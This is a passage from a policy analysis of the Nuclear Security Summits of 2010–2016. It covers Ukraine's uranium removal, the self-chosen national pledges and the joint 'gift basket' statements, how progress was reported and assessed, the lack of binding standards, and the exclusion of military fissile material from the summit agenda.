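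Ukraine had shipped out its uranium within two years, but more than a decade later it still had no working Neutron Source, which Washington had promised would be fully operational by 2014. In March 2014, the White House's *Joint Statement by the United States and Ukraine* announced that construction was complete, but equipment still had to be installed and tested. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian strike knocks out power at Kharkiv nuclear subcritical facility, IAEA reports* dates the project's completion to 6 October 2021. According to the IAEA, the facility was still being commissioned before the war and did not operate after it began. Russian weapons hit the institute's grounds 74 times between 24 February and 22 July 2022.

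When leaders met in The Hague in March 2014, Russia had just seized Crimea, and Ukraine had also lost faith in the assurances that Obama had reaffirmed in 2010. Ukraine's acting foreign minister, Andrii Deshchytsia, told the leaders that some politicians at home wanted the country to produce nuclear weapons again, but that for the government this option was "not on the table", according to Beyond Nuclear's *Statement by H.E. Andrii Deshchytsia, Acting Minister for Foreign Affairs of Ukraine* (2014). Ukraine still defended the removal of its HEU at the summit. In the American Presidency Project's *Statement by Leaders of Chile, Czech Republic, Denmark, Georgia, Hungary, Mexico*, it joined eleven other states in declaring that giving up HEU had brought "clear and tangible benefits".

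In its *National Statement* to the last Nuclear Security Summit, in 2016, Ukraine thanked the United States for its help with the highly enriched uranium (HEU) but called the Budapest Memorandum "senseless" after Russia's violations. Ukraine also reported that its regulator had lost control of a research reactor in Sevastopol and of more than 1,200 radioactive sources in Crimea. The reactor ran on low-enriched fuel. The 25 kilograms of fresh HEU at Sevastopol University had been removed in December 2010, a little over three years before Russian forces took the city. That uranium went to Russia, so removing it did not keep it from the Russian state, but it could no longer go missing in the confusion of the takeover.

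### The American promise to ratify two treaties

The United States was slow to keep a promise, made in its 2010 national statement, to speed up its efforts to ratify the nuclear terrorism convention and the Amendment to the physical protection convention. Obama sent Congress the necessary legislation in April 2011, but a year later it was still stuck in the judiciary committees of both houses. By then Britain, Germany and Argentina had ratified the Amendment, as they had pledged.

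The United States repeated the promise in Seoul. In March 2014, as leaders were meeting in The Hague, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Summit Showed Continued Commitment to Global Security, Questions Remain* (2014) pointed out that the United States had still not ratified either treaty. It ratified both in 2015.

The summits were supposed to work by putting pressure on leaders, but Obama, who had started the series and wanted the treaties, could not pass the necessary legislation on his own. The United States also listed its record budget request for nuclear security as a national commitment, and Congress then approved less than he had asked for. Ukraine's pledge, by contrast, needed a decision by the president and his security council, and another country helped to pay for it. A house gift was therefore more dependable when the person announcing it could also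 carry it out. Technical obstacles could delay a pledge too. The United States had promised to convert its six remaining HEU-fuelled reactors once a suitable fuel existed, and in 2012 the fuel was still in development.

### Choosing, reporting and checking

States chose their own pledges and could include steps they had already taken. The organisers allowed this, inviting leaders to present recent achievements as well as plans. At least nine of the 53 pledges marked as completed in 2012 describe steps that governments had taken before the first summit. Finland had received its peer review mission in June 2009, and the United Kingdom had ratified the nuclear terrorism convention that September. The United Arab Emirates had signed an agreement on radiation detectors for its ports in December 2009, and Chile had shipped out its 18 kilograms of HEU in early 2010.

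Leaving out these nine lowers the completion rate only slightly, to 44 of 57, or 77 percent. The summit may also have contributed to these nine, since governments had known for a year that it was coming. It is harder to correct for pledges that came after the summit but were already in progress. Kazakhstan's fuel shipments, for example, completed a project that had been under way for years.

States could also leave their most difficult problems out of their pledges. Germany promised only to ratify the Amendment and did so within months, but its pledge did not cover a research reactor in Munich that used about 35 kilograms of HEU fuel a year. German lawmakers had required the operator to switch to less enriched fuel by the end of 2010, but that year Bavaria's premier extended the deadline to 2018. Cann and colleagues expected Germany's HEU stock to grow as a result. Poland, by contrast, had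 no pledge on the 2010 list but sent more than 450 kilograms of HEU in spent fuel to Russia within a year, about twice as much as Ukraine removed in two years.

Some later pledges were more ambitious. In 2012 Italy promised to send its excess HEU and plutonium to the United States by the next summit, and at that summit, held in The Hague in 2014, it announced that it had done so. Japan pledged in The Hague to give up more than 500 kilograms of HEU and plutonium, much of it well suited to a crude bomb. Poland pledged there to remove its last HEU by 2016 and finished in September of that year.

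Governments wrote their own progress reports and chose what to include. Many reports became longer and clearer between 2012 and 2016, but without a common format, readers could not easily compare countries or notice omissions. Ukraine's last report, the Nuclear Security Summit's *National Progress Report* (2016), describes the strengthening of security at its nuclear sites as "a constant process", which gives readers nothing to verify. Seventeen states proposed a standard reporting template in 2016, but there were no later summits at which to use it.

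No summit body compared the reports with the original pledges. The Arms Control Association and its partners did, but their researchers had no access to nuclear sites. For their 2016 and 2018 reports, they sent draft profiles to the embassies in Washington so that governments could correct or add to them. This probably reduced errors, but governments were more likely to add missing achievements than to admit failures. The organisations also wanted the summits to succeed, and their 2012 assessment calls the process "effective" in its opening summary. But they published enough detail for others to question their verdicts.

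Cann and colleagues compare this arrangement with the 2015 Paris climate conference, where governments also chose their own national targets but agreed on a detailed system for monitoring and reporting. They think more consistent reporting would have made the nuclear summits more accountable and shown whether the pledges were sufficient. Even a perfect completion rate could not have shown that the pledges were sufficient, because a state can keep every promise and still guard its material badly.

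The lack of inspectors probably did less harm than it would have in an arms control agreement. A country that secured its own uranium lost little if a neighbour failed to do the same, so it had no strong reason to wait for proof. Countries could still exaggerate their progress, delay or promise very little. Other governments could respond by asking questions, offering help or agreeing a more precise joint pledge with willing states.

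## Joint pledges by groups of states, 2012–2016

At the Seoul summit in March 2012, groups of governments began signing joint statements pledging the same set of actions. This gave governments an option between the communiqué that everyone endorsed and the national commitments that each made alone. The organisers called the joint statements gift baskets, after the "house gifts" of 2010. Holgate, in her essay for Kutchesfahani and colleagues, describes them as collective pledges that went beyond the communiqués. Hosts of the AI summits have since collected similar opt-in pledges.

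Davenport (2024), in *Nuclear Disarmament Summits*, lists 13 gift baskets from 2012, 14 from 2014 and 18 from 2016. Many were new versions of earlier ones, so the 45 statements cover 28 subjects. Baskets at all three summits covered transport security, nuclear smuggling, radioactive sources, training centres and a new type of reactor fuel. In 2016, 27 states signed a statement on insider threats, meaning employees who steal material or help an attacker, and 22 promised to convert or shut down any civil research reactors they still ran on HEU. The Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Cyber Security* (2016) was backed by 29 states. The smallest groups had three members, and the largest, which set up the Contact Group, had 40. Over the three summits, 51 of the 53 participating states signed at least one basket.

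### How governments put a basket together

Gift baskets had no fixed format. Usually one government took the lead, drafted a text and looked for others to sign it. Japan led on transport, Jordan on smuggling, Britain on protecting sensitive information and Indonesia on model legislation. The lead could change. According to the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Nuclear Training and Support Centres*, the United States led the basket on those centres in 2012 and Italy took over in 2014. A government that disliked a text could decline to sign it but could not block it.

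The Dutch basket on nuclear forensics, the analysis of seized material to find out where it came from, took years of preparation. The 2010 summit had called for better methods, and the Netherlands Forensics Institute started work on a joint statement before the Seoul meeting. It then wrote a white paper on what the group should deliver by 2014. The institute opened an online platform for experts, compiled a lexicon of more than 300 terms with help from over two dozen countries, surveyed laboratories' methods and designed a training course. Experts from 30 countries met in January 2014 to identify the remaining gaps. Two months later in The Hague, 24 states signed the statement, which announced tools that the group had already produced.

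States had to sign each new version of a joint pledge, or "gift basket", separately, and some did not sign again. Eight of the 2014 baskets updated earlier ones. Seven of the eight gained signatories, but three of those seven also lost some.

### The statement on strengthening implementation

In 2014 the three countries that hosted summits, the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands, proposed a statement called "Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation". It dealt with the IAEA's guidance, which governments were free to ignore. The 35 states that signed it in The Hague made four promises, explained in NTI's *Joint Statement on “Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation” (INFCIRC/869) Guide for Implementation*:

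- They subscribed to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fundamentals, which describe twelve elements of a national system, including legislation, penalties, threat assessment and plans for responding to an incident.
- They undertook to "meet the intent" of four more detailed IAEA documents. These cover nuclear material and facilities, radioactive material, radioactive sources, and material outside official control.
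- They promised to assess their own security, host peer review missions periodically and act on the recommendations.
- They promised that managers and staff responsible for nuclear security would be "demonstrably competent".

The signatories also agreed to take at least one more step before the 2016 summit. They could choose from a list of 14 actions, including improving cyber security at nuclear facilities, lending experts for reviews in other countries and giving money to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund.

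Following the guidance on nuclear material takes considerable work. A government has to define the kind of attackers its sites must be able to withstand, known as the design basis threat. It then has to require several layers of protection, with the strictest measures for the most dangerous material, and check that staff are trustworthy. Holgate argues that by writing such guidance into national regulations, the signatories were "essentially making these voluntary guidelines binding at the national level". This is true only where a government changed its rules. Tobey points out that the statement itself was a political commitment, not a legal obligation, and the phrase "meet the intent" left each government to judge whether its rules came close enough. The statement also had no explicit reporting requirement, according to the Nuclear Security Summit's 2016 *Joint Statement on Consolidated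 Reporting*.

According to Davenport, governments had generally regarded the IAEA's peer review missions as a service for countries with poor security, but during the summits came to see them as good practice. However, the signatories didn't set a date for a first mission or an interval between missions. The agency reviewed Australia, South Korea and the United States between July 2013 and June 2014. All three signed the statement, but most of that period came before the Hague summit, so the statement does little to explain these reviews.

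Two years later, a smaller group made the promise about competent staff more specific. In the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Certified Training* (2016), Canada, the Netherlands, the United States and others backed professional certification for people who manage nuclear security. The World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS) already offered such certification online.

### From summit document to IAEA circular

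On 9 October 2014, the Netherlands sent the implementation statement to the IAEA on behalf of all 35 signatories and asked the agency to bring it to the attention of every member state. The agency published it later that month as an information circular, INFCIRC/869, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2014). The agency's members do not vote on such circulars, and publication does not make them IAEA policy. But publication allowed governments that had never been invited to a summit to join the pledge just by writing to the IAEA's Director General and committing to carry it out. They could also report their progress by letter, which the agency could pass on to other members.

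Eleven baskets became circulars in this way, including those on transport, forensics, radioactive sources and the use of HEU, though most attracted little interest from uninvited states. The HEU circular, INFCIRC/912, included a standard form for governments to report their stocks and their plans to reduce them, but few used it. Hiroshima for Peace, which publishes a survey of countries' nuclear policies, looked at six of the 21 participating states that held HEU and found that only Australia and Norway had submitted the form.

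Joining through the circular did help summit participants that had not signed the implementation statement in The Hague. There were 18 of them, including four nuclear-armed states (Russia, China, India and Pakistan) and South Africa, which has a large stock of HEU. Jordan became the 36th state to join on 13 November 2015, and the White House noted that it was the first to do so outside the summit process. China and India announced their support at the 2016 summit and then wrote to the IAEA. *Communication of 26 May 2016 from the Permanent Mission* (IAEA, 2016) covers China's letter, and *Communication of 20 June 2016 From the Permanent Mission of India* (IAEA, 2016) covers India's. Switzerland joined in February 2020, bringing the total to 39.

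Several sources give lower totals. The figure of 36 was correct after Jordan joined, but Holgate still used it in a 2018 essay, even though she mentions there that China and India had signed. Tobey's figure of 38 includes China and India but predates Switzerland's signing. WINS's *Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation* also lists 36 states, but these are the original 35 and Switzerland, without Jordan, China or India, probably because the IAEA published the Chinese and Indian letters as separate circulars and the Swiss letter as an addendum to INFCIRC/869. All four states that joined later had taken part in the summits, so publication had not brought any state from outside the summits into this basket.

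China had not joined any baskets at the earlier summits, according to Hui Zhang's *China Makes Significant Nuclear Security Pledges at 2016 Summit*, published by the Belfer Center. It changed its policy in 2016, signing six new baskets and the implementation statement. It thereby agreed to follow IAEA principles in its national rules and to let foreign experts evaluate its procedures periodically. Zhang welcomed this but listed remaining work, including new regulations and realistic exercises in which mock attackers test a site's guards.

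### The 2015 progress report

In March 2015, Cann and colleagues published an assessment of the 14 baskets from The Hague and one from 2012 on medical isotopes, which had a 2015 deadline. They drew mainly on summit documents and on speeches at the IAEA's annual conference in September 2014. Where possible, they asked officials and foreign embassies in Washington to confirm or clarify the information. Much of what they learned privately came from the American sherpa's team, although the United States had signed 13 of the 15 statements and led several of them.

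The researchers did not calculate a completion rate, and many of the baskets contained nothing definite to count. The table sorts the 15 statements roughly from most to least specific.

| Subject | Lead | States | What the signatories undertook | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive sources | United States | 23 | Secure all sources in the most dangerous category | 2016 |
| Medical isotopes | None named | 4 | Support converting European production to processes without HEU | 2015 |
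| Smuggling | Jordan | 20 | Review laws, share lessons and hold workshops, with the states named for each task | 2016 |
| Transport | Japan | 5 | Run a working group and joint exercises | 2016 |
| Implementation | The three summit hosts | 35 | Apply IAEA guidance, host reviews and take one further action | 2016, for the further action only |
| Reactor fuel | None named | 5 | Develop and test a denser low-enriched fuel | None |
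| Maritime trade | United States | 13 | Maintain radiation detectors at large ports and help others install them | None |
| Forensics | Netherlands | 24 | Support and improve four shared tools | None |
| Model legislation | Indonesia | 29 | Promote a kit for drafting national laws | None |
| Information security | United Kingdom | 35 | Strengthen protection, with 13 optional measures | None |
| Training centres | Italy | 31 | Cooperate through a network | None |
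| Resolution 1540 | None named | 32 | Implement the resolution and "consider" further steps | None |
| Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism | United States and Russia | 7 | Continue the initiative's work | None |
| Countries free of HEU | None named | 12 | Encourage others to give up HEU | None |
| Military material and disarmament | None named | 15 | Call for more openness about military stocks | None |

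Cann and colleagues concluded that baskets worked better when they had clear goals, a plan for reaching them and some form of reporting. The smuggling basket had all of these. Its text listed which states had passed laws, held workshops or shared information since the previous summits, and which states would do so before the next one. All 20 signatories had taken some action to build their capabilities. Jordan had set up a counter-smuggling team led by its armed forces and hosted a workshop for the other signatories at the Dead Sea. Lithuania had reviewed its defences and created a permanent group to coordinate 13 institutions.

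Britain organised the basket on information security in a similar way. It asked the 31 states that had signed in 2012 to report their progress, then published the results in an annex two years later. Davenport thinks this openness contributed to a high completion rate. But only 21 countries and the European Union reported, so about a third of the original signatories probably did not.

Indonesia's basket had no deadline after 2014, but it did produce a model law that other countries could adapt or compare with their existing legislation. Indonesia wrote it with VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that advises on treaty implementation. By the end of 2014, more than a dozen states had asked VERTIC to review their laws. Common problems included inconsistent definitions and failure to cover all the relevant international agreements.

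The joint pledge on medical isotopes fell behind schedule, although it had a precise goal and a deadline. Hospitals use molybdenum-99 in millions of diagnostic procedures each year, and producers traditionally make it by irradiating small pieces of highly enriched uranium (HEU) in a reactor. In 2012 Belgium, France, the Netherlands and the United States promised to support converting European production away from HEU by 2015, "subject to regulatory approvals". Belgian officials said their plant was on schedule, but the Dutch plant was unlikely to convert before 2017. Together, the two plants supplied about half of the world's molybdenum-99.

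A research project at the University of Texas publicly accused the Netherlands of violating its pledge less than two weeks before the country hosted the 2014 summit. The project blamed the plant's owner for refusing American money and technical help, while Dutch and American officials blamed technical difficulties. The plant was not converted by the deadline, but having a deadline allowed critics to accuse a named government of breaking a specific promise. No government had been similarly embarrassed when the 2012 communiqué's target date for the Amendment to the physical protection convention passed.

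Technical problems also held up the reactor fuel basket. Some powerful research reactors can stop using HEU only if engineers can pack more uranium into a low-enriched fuel. The members divided the work. The United States sent South Korea 110 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, South Korea turned it into 100 kilograms of uranium-molybdenum powder, and a French company was to make the fuel for testing in French and Belgian reactors. After an unsuccessful test, the group had to go back to small test plates. Dividing the work this way suited the task, but more political pressure could not have solved the engineering problem.

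Other joint pledges were largely declarations. Of the 12 signatories of the statement on countries free of HEU, seven were already free of it when the first summit met in April 2010, and the other five had removed theirs by the end of 2013. The signatories were describing past achievements to encourage other countries. The statement on Resolution 1540 repeated a duty all UN members already had and asked signatories only to consider doing more.

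Even the implementation statement had gained no new signatories by early 2015, and none of its 35 signatories had sent the IAEA a progress report. But Cann and colleagues were writing only a year after the summit, too early to judge changes in national regulations. Their conclusion about clear goals is plausible, though the comparison does not prove it, because governments already determined to act may have been the most willing to sign a precise text.

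### Speed, depth and missing signatures

One clear advantage of gift baskets was that states could agree to them quickly. The Amendment to the physical protection convention took almost eleven years to enter into force, while the implementation statement had 35 signatories as soon as the hosts presented it. But the Amendment is legally binding, and more than a hundred states had ratified it by the time it took effect. Tobey thinks governments could have combined the two methods by pledging at a summit to apply the Amendment before it took effect.

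Small groups could also commit to more than all 53 states could agree on in their heavily qualified communiqués. The group on radioactive sources, for example, set a date for securing the most dangerous ones. Naomi Egel (2016), in *The Nuclear Security Summits: Welcoming Strangers Bearing Gifts*, calls this approach pragmatic because states can contribute what their circumstances allow without having to find terms that everyone accepts. She is less certain that it would lead to sustained effort once governments had picked the "low-hanging fruit". The groups behind the isotope and fuel baskets did attempt difficult tasks, but they fell behind on those tasks.

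A stricter text could lose signatories. Nine states that had signed the 2012 statement on radioactive sources, including Finland, Malaysia, Poland and Switzerland, did not sign the 2014 version, which set a deadline. Other states signed in their place. Nobody has published the nine states' reasons, and the deadline may not have been one of them.

The more serious weakness was that the countries with the most material could decline to sign. Russia holds more weapons-usable material than any other country, but in 2014 it signed only one of the 14 baskets, the one on the Global Initiative, which it led with the United States. Pakistan also signed only one, on training centres, and China and India signed none. A separate basket on the Global Partnership did not appear that year because the other G8 members had excluded Russia over Ukraine.

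Some states that stayed out of a joint pledge still did related work. China did not sign the maritime basket, but a port in Shanghai had the kind of radiation detection system the basket covered, and the IAEA took officials to see it in August 2014. Pakistan's training centre held an international course on radioactive sources that December. But these governments had not promised the others to continue or expand such work.

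Davenport sees the later signatures of China and India as evidence that the baskets created momentum and built norms. Both countries also joined the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Countering Nuclear Smuggling* (2016), having not signed the 2014 version. But direct diplomacy may have been as important in China's case. According to China's national report, published by the Nuclear Security Summit, Xi Jinping and Obama agreed in September 2015 to hold an annual dialogue on nuclear security. The first round took place on 20 February 2016, less than six weeks before China announced that it would sign the implementation statement. Russia and Pakistan have never joined that statement.

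## What the summits left out: binding standards and military material

Every commitment at the Nuclear Security Summits was voluntary, so Russia and Pakistan broke no rule by staying out of the implementation statement. The summits also dealt almost entirely with civil material, although military programmes held more than four fifths of the world's weapons-usable stock. Both limits applied from the first meeting, and the organisers saw them as necessary to get so many governments to attend.

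### Rules without a standard

The White House's *Communiqué of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit* (2010) describes nuclear security as a matter of national efforts "undertaken on a voluntary basis by States". The leaders agreed to work on their existing commitments in ways consistent with national laws and policies, so a government with weak laws could meet its commitments without changing those laws. The White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016) applies the same condition to the action plans that ended the series.

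The voluntary summit texts mattered more because existing law set no clear minimum. Bunn wrote in 2010 that the Amended Convention "contains no particular standards for how secure nuclear material should be". Tobey, who quotes this criticism, finds the same gap in Resolution 1540, which requires "appropriate, effective" protection without giving further detail.

The Amended Convention contains twelve principles, which Kees Nederlof, a retired ambassador, explains in an essay for Kutchesfahani and colleagues. Under these principles, a state needs legislation, a competent authority, a threat assessment and emergency plans, and it must make licence holders responsible for their sites. The first gives the state sole responsibility for the whole system. A government can follow all twelve and still have poor security. For example, it must assess the threat, but it may conclude that its sites need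 to withstand only a couple of unarmed intruders.

Belgium's government, for example, moved to place armed guards at nuclear facilities, some of which held HEU, only after the Paris attacks of November 2015. By then Belgium had taken part in three summits, and outside assessors had marked its 2010 pledge of money to the IAEA as kept. No international rule required armed guards. In November 2015 Belgian investigators also learned that the Paris attackers had spied on a senior Belgian nuclear official, according to The Intercept's *Obama’s Nuclear Security Summit Neglects 98 Percent of the World’s Bomb-Ready Uranium* (2016). The nearby attacks, rather than the summits, seem to have prompted the decision to add guards.

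Rohlfing had used the same weakness as an example nearly two years earlier in *Remarks by Joan Rohlfing*, a speech at the launch of NTI's 2014 index of nuclear security. Most countries with weapons-usable material required armed guards on site, she said, but at some facilities staff would have to call the local police or a military unit and wait. She blamed the lack of a shared system with common standards, a body with the power to oversee them, and a way to hold negligent governments to account. She wanted the IAEA to turn its guidance into international standards. Two months later, 35 governments promised to meet the intent of that guidance, which was a partial remedy for the countries that signed.

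A binding standard might not have worked better. Governments took almost eleven years to bring the Amendment into force, even though it left the details to them, and a text with detailed requirements would probably have taken longer or attracted fewer parties. Parties also do not always honour binding duties. The original Convention obliged them to inform the IAEA of the laws they had passed to implement it, but Nederlof reports that only a small portion did. The IAEA, which is supposed to pass this information on to all the parties, has been reluctant to reveal how many comply.

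Even so, a few simple requirements could have made a difference. It is much easier to check whether a site with HEU has armed guards than whether its protection is "appropriate", and a government whose sites had none would have had to explain why. A 2016 column on the opinion site Common Dreams complained that Obama's series was ending with "a patchwork of policies" instead of legal requirements and universal standards. It also described tons of material in 25 countries as "still unsecured", which is an overstatement because some of those countries guarded their material much better than others.

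Neakrase (2026), who works at NTI, writes in *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* that the gap remains and that the Amended Convention is still the only binding agreement of its kind. When the parties review the Convention in 2027, she wants them to reaffirm that it is adequate, apply it better and agree to hold regular reviews. She does not ask them to add detailed standards. Because consensus is so hard to reach, she expects more from smaller groups of willing states.

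### The sentence about leaders

American officials tried to write into the 2016 communiqué the principle that leaders cannot delegate responsibility for nuclear material. The principle would have had no legal force, but it would have made it politically harder for a leader who had signed it to blame a ministry or a plant operator after a theft. Other governments accepted a weaker sentence that did not specify what leaders were responsible for or rule out delegating that responsibility. Elsewhere in the communiqué, the leaders reaffirmed "the fundamental responsibility of States", the formula they had used since 2010.

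Tobey takes this as a clear sign that some leaders were reluctant to accept responsibility. He does not name the governments, and some may have had other reasons. For example, NTI was urging countries to strengthen independent nuclear regulators, and a government could argue that a head of state should not take personal charge of matters the law assigns to a regulator. Still, participants who could not agree on one unenforceable sentence about themselves were unlikely to agree on binding rules for their nuclear sites.

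### How much material the civil rules covered

When the series ended in 2016, the world had an estimated 1,366 tonnes of HEU and 507 tonnes of plutonium, or 1,873 tonnes in all. By Tobey's figures, military programmes held about 83 percent of this, or roughly 1,555 tonnes. The Amended Convention applies only to material used for peaceful purposes, so the main international rules covered at most the other 17 percent, about 318 tonnes. Nunn pointed out the Convention's limit to peaceful uses on the last day of the summits, while welcoming the news that the Amendment would take effect.

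The civil share was far smaller for HEU alone. The Intercept cites a US Department of Energy estimate of 2 to 3 percent, or 27 to 41 tonnes. Most of the 318 tonnes must therefore have been plutonium, but the summits' best-known results, the removals and reactor conversions, mainly concerned HEU.

That small share was still dangerous. Common Dreams counts the roughly 200 kilograms of HEU removed from Ukraine as enough for four bombs. At 50 kilograms per bomb, 27 tonnes would be enough for more than 500, although some civil HEU is less enriched and a bomb would need more of it.

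"Military" is also a broad label, covering material in warheads, production stocks, fuel for naval reactors and material that governments have declared surplus. According to The Intercept, the United States had set aside about 150 of its 600 tons of military HEU for the navy's ships. The same material can also change category. South Africa made its hundreds of kilograms of HEU for a weapons programme it later abandoned, and now holds them under IAEA safeguards as a state without nuclear weapons.

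The most recent estimates, published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), put the total at about 1,810 tonnes at the start of 2025. Of this, 1,240 tonnes was HEU and 570 tonnes was plutonium. The table shows who holds the material, based on IPFM figures as they appear in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

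| Holder | HEU, tonnes | In or available for weapons | Plutonium, tonnes | In or available for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 680 | 672 | 193 | 88 |
| United States | 476 | 361 | 88 | 38 |
| France | 29 | 25 | 105 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 22 | 120 | 3 |
| China | 14 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| All others | about 17 | about 6 | about 58 | about 2 |
| World (rounded) | 1,240 | 1,100 | 565 | 140 |

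The HEU total is 126 tonnes lower than the 2016 estimate, but governments may not have got rid of that much. The current figure includes only uranium that has not been in a reactor, and the estimate for Russia's weapons stock alone could be off by 120 tonnes either way.

Material in weapons or available for them amounts to 1,240 tonnes, about 69 percent of the total. The older figure of 83 percent is not directly comparable because it also counted naval reserves and surplus weapons plutonium as military. Civil material gives a better comparison. Britain, France and Russia own about 282 tonnes of civil plutonium, states without nuclear weapons own 47 tonnes, and India has about 10 tonnes intended for a breeder reactor. Civil HEU adds roughly 22 tonnes, most of it American fuel for research reactors. Together these make about 360 tonnes, a fifth of the world's stock. That leaves about four-fifths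 outside the civil rules, a proportion that has hardly changed since the summits.

### Why governments kept military stocks out

Military nuclear programmes are central to the national security of the countries that have them, and those countries protect them with secrecy laws. Many of these governments refuse to include the programmes explicitly in international talks on nuclear security. The IAEA accordingly has no authority over military stocks, so its guidance does not formally apply to them, and the founding terms of the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism also exclude them. Hosts of the AI summits have likewise largely left out military AI.

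According to a fact sheet for the 2014 summit, quoted by The Intercept, military stocks were not formally off the agenda, but discussing them "could be an obstacle to achieving results in dealing with civil nuclear materials". Holgate, in her essay for Kutchesfahani and colleagues, lists the status of material in weapons programmes among the disputes that came up in every negotiation. She adds that fewer than ten countries hold military material, and that the other countries had never been able to explain precisely what they expected from those holders.

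The summit texts did mention military material. In 2010 the leaders reaffirmed that each state is responsible for keeping all its nuclear material secure, including the material in its weapons, and they repeated the point in 2014 and 2016. Resolution 1540 covers military stocks too. Tobey thinks civil guidance also influenced military practice indirectly, since people responsible for military stocks helped to write some of it, and he credits the communiqués with easing the tension between secrecy and international confidence. Other governments could quote the leaders' statement, but it assigned the responsibility to each state and promised no particular measure, report or visit, so the nuclear-armed states kept full control over what they disclosed.

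Secrecy had not always prevented cooperation, since Americans had earlier worked at Russian weapons storage sites. Russia and the United States together hold more than 90 percent of the material in or available for weapons, so an arrangement between them would have covered most of it. By 2016, however, their cooperation inside Russia had almost ended.

### Were military sites safe anyway?

Leaving out military stocks would have mattered less if those stocks had been reliably guarded. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through several barriers at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the main American storage site for HEU. According to The Intercept, half an hour passed before anyone arrested them. The incident shows that expensive defences can fail at a military site in a rich country that was leading the campaign for better nuclear security,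 though it does not prove that thieves could have left with uranium. Tobey attributes the failure to complacency.

Other evidence also suggests that military material is vulnerable. Rohlfing mentioned news reports that guards at an important British nuclear weapons site had missed patrols because they were asleep. The American ambassador to Pakistan wrote in a 2010 cable that her main concern was an insider gradually smuggling out enough material for a weapon, rather than militants stealing a complete one. Fences and soldiers do little to stop an insider, and a large military programme employs many people with access.

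NTI's *Military Materials Security Study Group* calls it a common misconception that military material is more secure than civil material. The incidents support only the weaker claim that military ownership does not guarantee good security. Civil sites have had serious break-ins too, and secrecy prevents outsiders from properly comparing civil and military security. This is an argument for more openness, because other countries have to take a nuclear-armed government's assurances on trust.

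### Proposals to close the gap

NTI's study group included former military and security officials from China, France, Pakistan, Russia, Britain and the United States. It reported in November 2015, in time for the last summit, and Lugar and Bieniawski present its recommendations in *Bridging the Military Nuclear Materials Gap*. The group's chairs, who included Nunn, argued that terrorists would look for the least protected material, regardless of whether a government called it civil or military. NTI also proposed that states protect their military material to at least the same standard as comparable civil material.

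The group believed governments could build confidence in their security without giving away sensitive details. Tobey suggests that Russia and the United States could describe the kinds of improvements they had made together at Russian sites while keeping the tactical details confidential. This description would serve as an informal standard for others. Holgate would begin with the three countries that already publish something about the security of their weapons material (the United States and, to a lesser degree, Britain and France), then bring in China and Russia, and finally the remaining nuclear-armed states.

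These plans are modest and do not require any country to disarm. Former officials from six nuclear-armed countries were able to discuss the subject and produce recommendations, which suggests that secrecy was not an absolute barrier. But they no longer spoke for their governments, and the leaders who met in 2016 only repeated their general sentence about material in weapons.

### The disarmament statement

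In the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on In Larger Security* (2016), the second version of a gift basket from 2014, sixteen countries without nuclear weapons argued that nuclear security could not improve if governments worked only on the "relatively small quantity" of material in peaceful use and ignored the vast military stocks. The group included Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Mexico and South Africa. They accepted that nuclear-armed states were primarily responsible for securing their own weapons, but claimed a right to demand that those states secure, reduce and irreversibly eliminate both the weapons and the material.

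The statement argues that terrorists might steal military material, so its owners should protect it better and keep less of it. It also argues that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody uses them. A government can accept the first argument and reject the second, as NTI's study group in effect did. Combining them made the statement harder for any nuclear-armed state to sign, and none did.

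Some American critics also thought the United States was asking others to do what it would not do itself. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO 2010) praised Obama's leadership but complained that he had taken no meaningful action to reduce the US stock of HEU. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association called insecure military stockpiles "the elephant in the room". The exception for navies also hindered a 2016 effort by some governments to have regions that no longer held any HEU recognised as HEU-free zones. Holgate reports that the effort failed because certain countries wanted to keep the option of using HEU in naval reactors.

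Holgate defends the narrow agenda, arguing that disarmament already had forums in Geneva and New York, where the debates were growing more bitter, and that the organisers wanted to keep those quarrels away from a subject on which agreement was possible. The sixteen states' text gives her argument some support. In it, they regretted that the 2015 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty had failed to agree on a final document, and that the treaty banning nuclear tests was still not in force twenty years after it was concluded. A summit that took on the same disputes could easily have failed to reach agreement too. In 2012, even the wording on disarmament had held up the communiqué until the last days.

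This defence is convincing on disarmament but weaker on the security of military material. Governments could have discussed how to stop employees from stealing plutonium without settling the future of nuclear weapons. The hosts could also have tried a gift basket for the few countries concerned, which no other participant could have blocked. The only 2014 basket devoted to military stocks became the sixteen states' statement, in which the signatories made demands of governments that had not signed it.

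Since then, the states with the largest stocks have moved further from what the sixteen demanded. IPFM reports that the United States ended its programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium in May 2025 and offered the material to industry. In October 2025 Russia formally withdrew from an agreement with the United States to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium. France has said it will reuse material from dismantled weapons in new ones if necessary.

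No one can know whether China, India, Pakistan or Russia would have refused to attend a summit with stricter terms, because no host proposed them. The fate of the sentence on leaders' responsibility suggests that the organisers were right to expect resistance. But Russia stayed away in 2016 despite their concessions. The summits had never required it to open any military sites.

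## Uninvited states and Russia's boycott

Most governments were never invited to the summits. Only 53 of the United Nations' 193 members took part in any of the four. Some of the uninvited states resented being left out and raised the grievance at the IAEA, where the summit countries wanted support for their proposals. Russia made a related complaint about unequal treatment when it chose to withdraw from the last summit.

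### How the organisers chose the guests

In *The controversial legacy of the Nuclear Security Summit* (2018), Leah Matchett reports that Samore and Holgate told her the Americans first aimed for a meeting of 25 states. According to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Summit Set to Host World Leaders*, the administration had confirmed 43 countries early in 2010 and 45 by 29 March. Two weeks later, 47 countries, including the host, met in Washington for the first summit.

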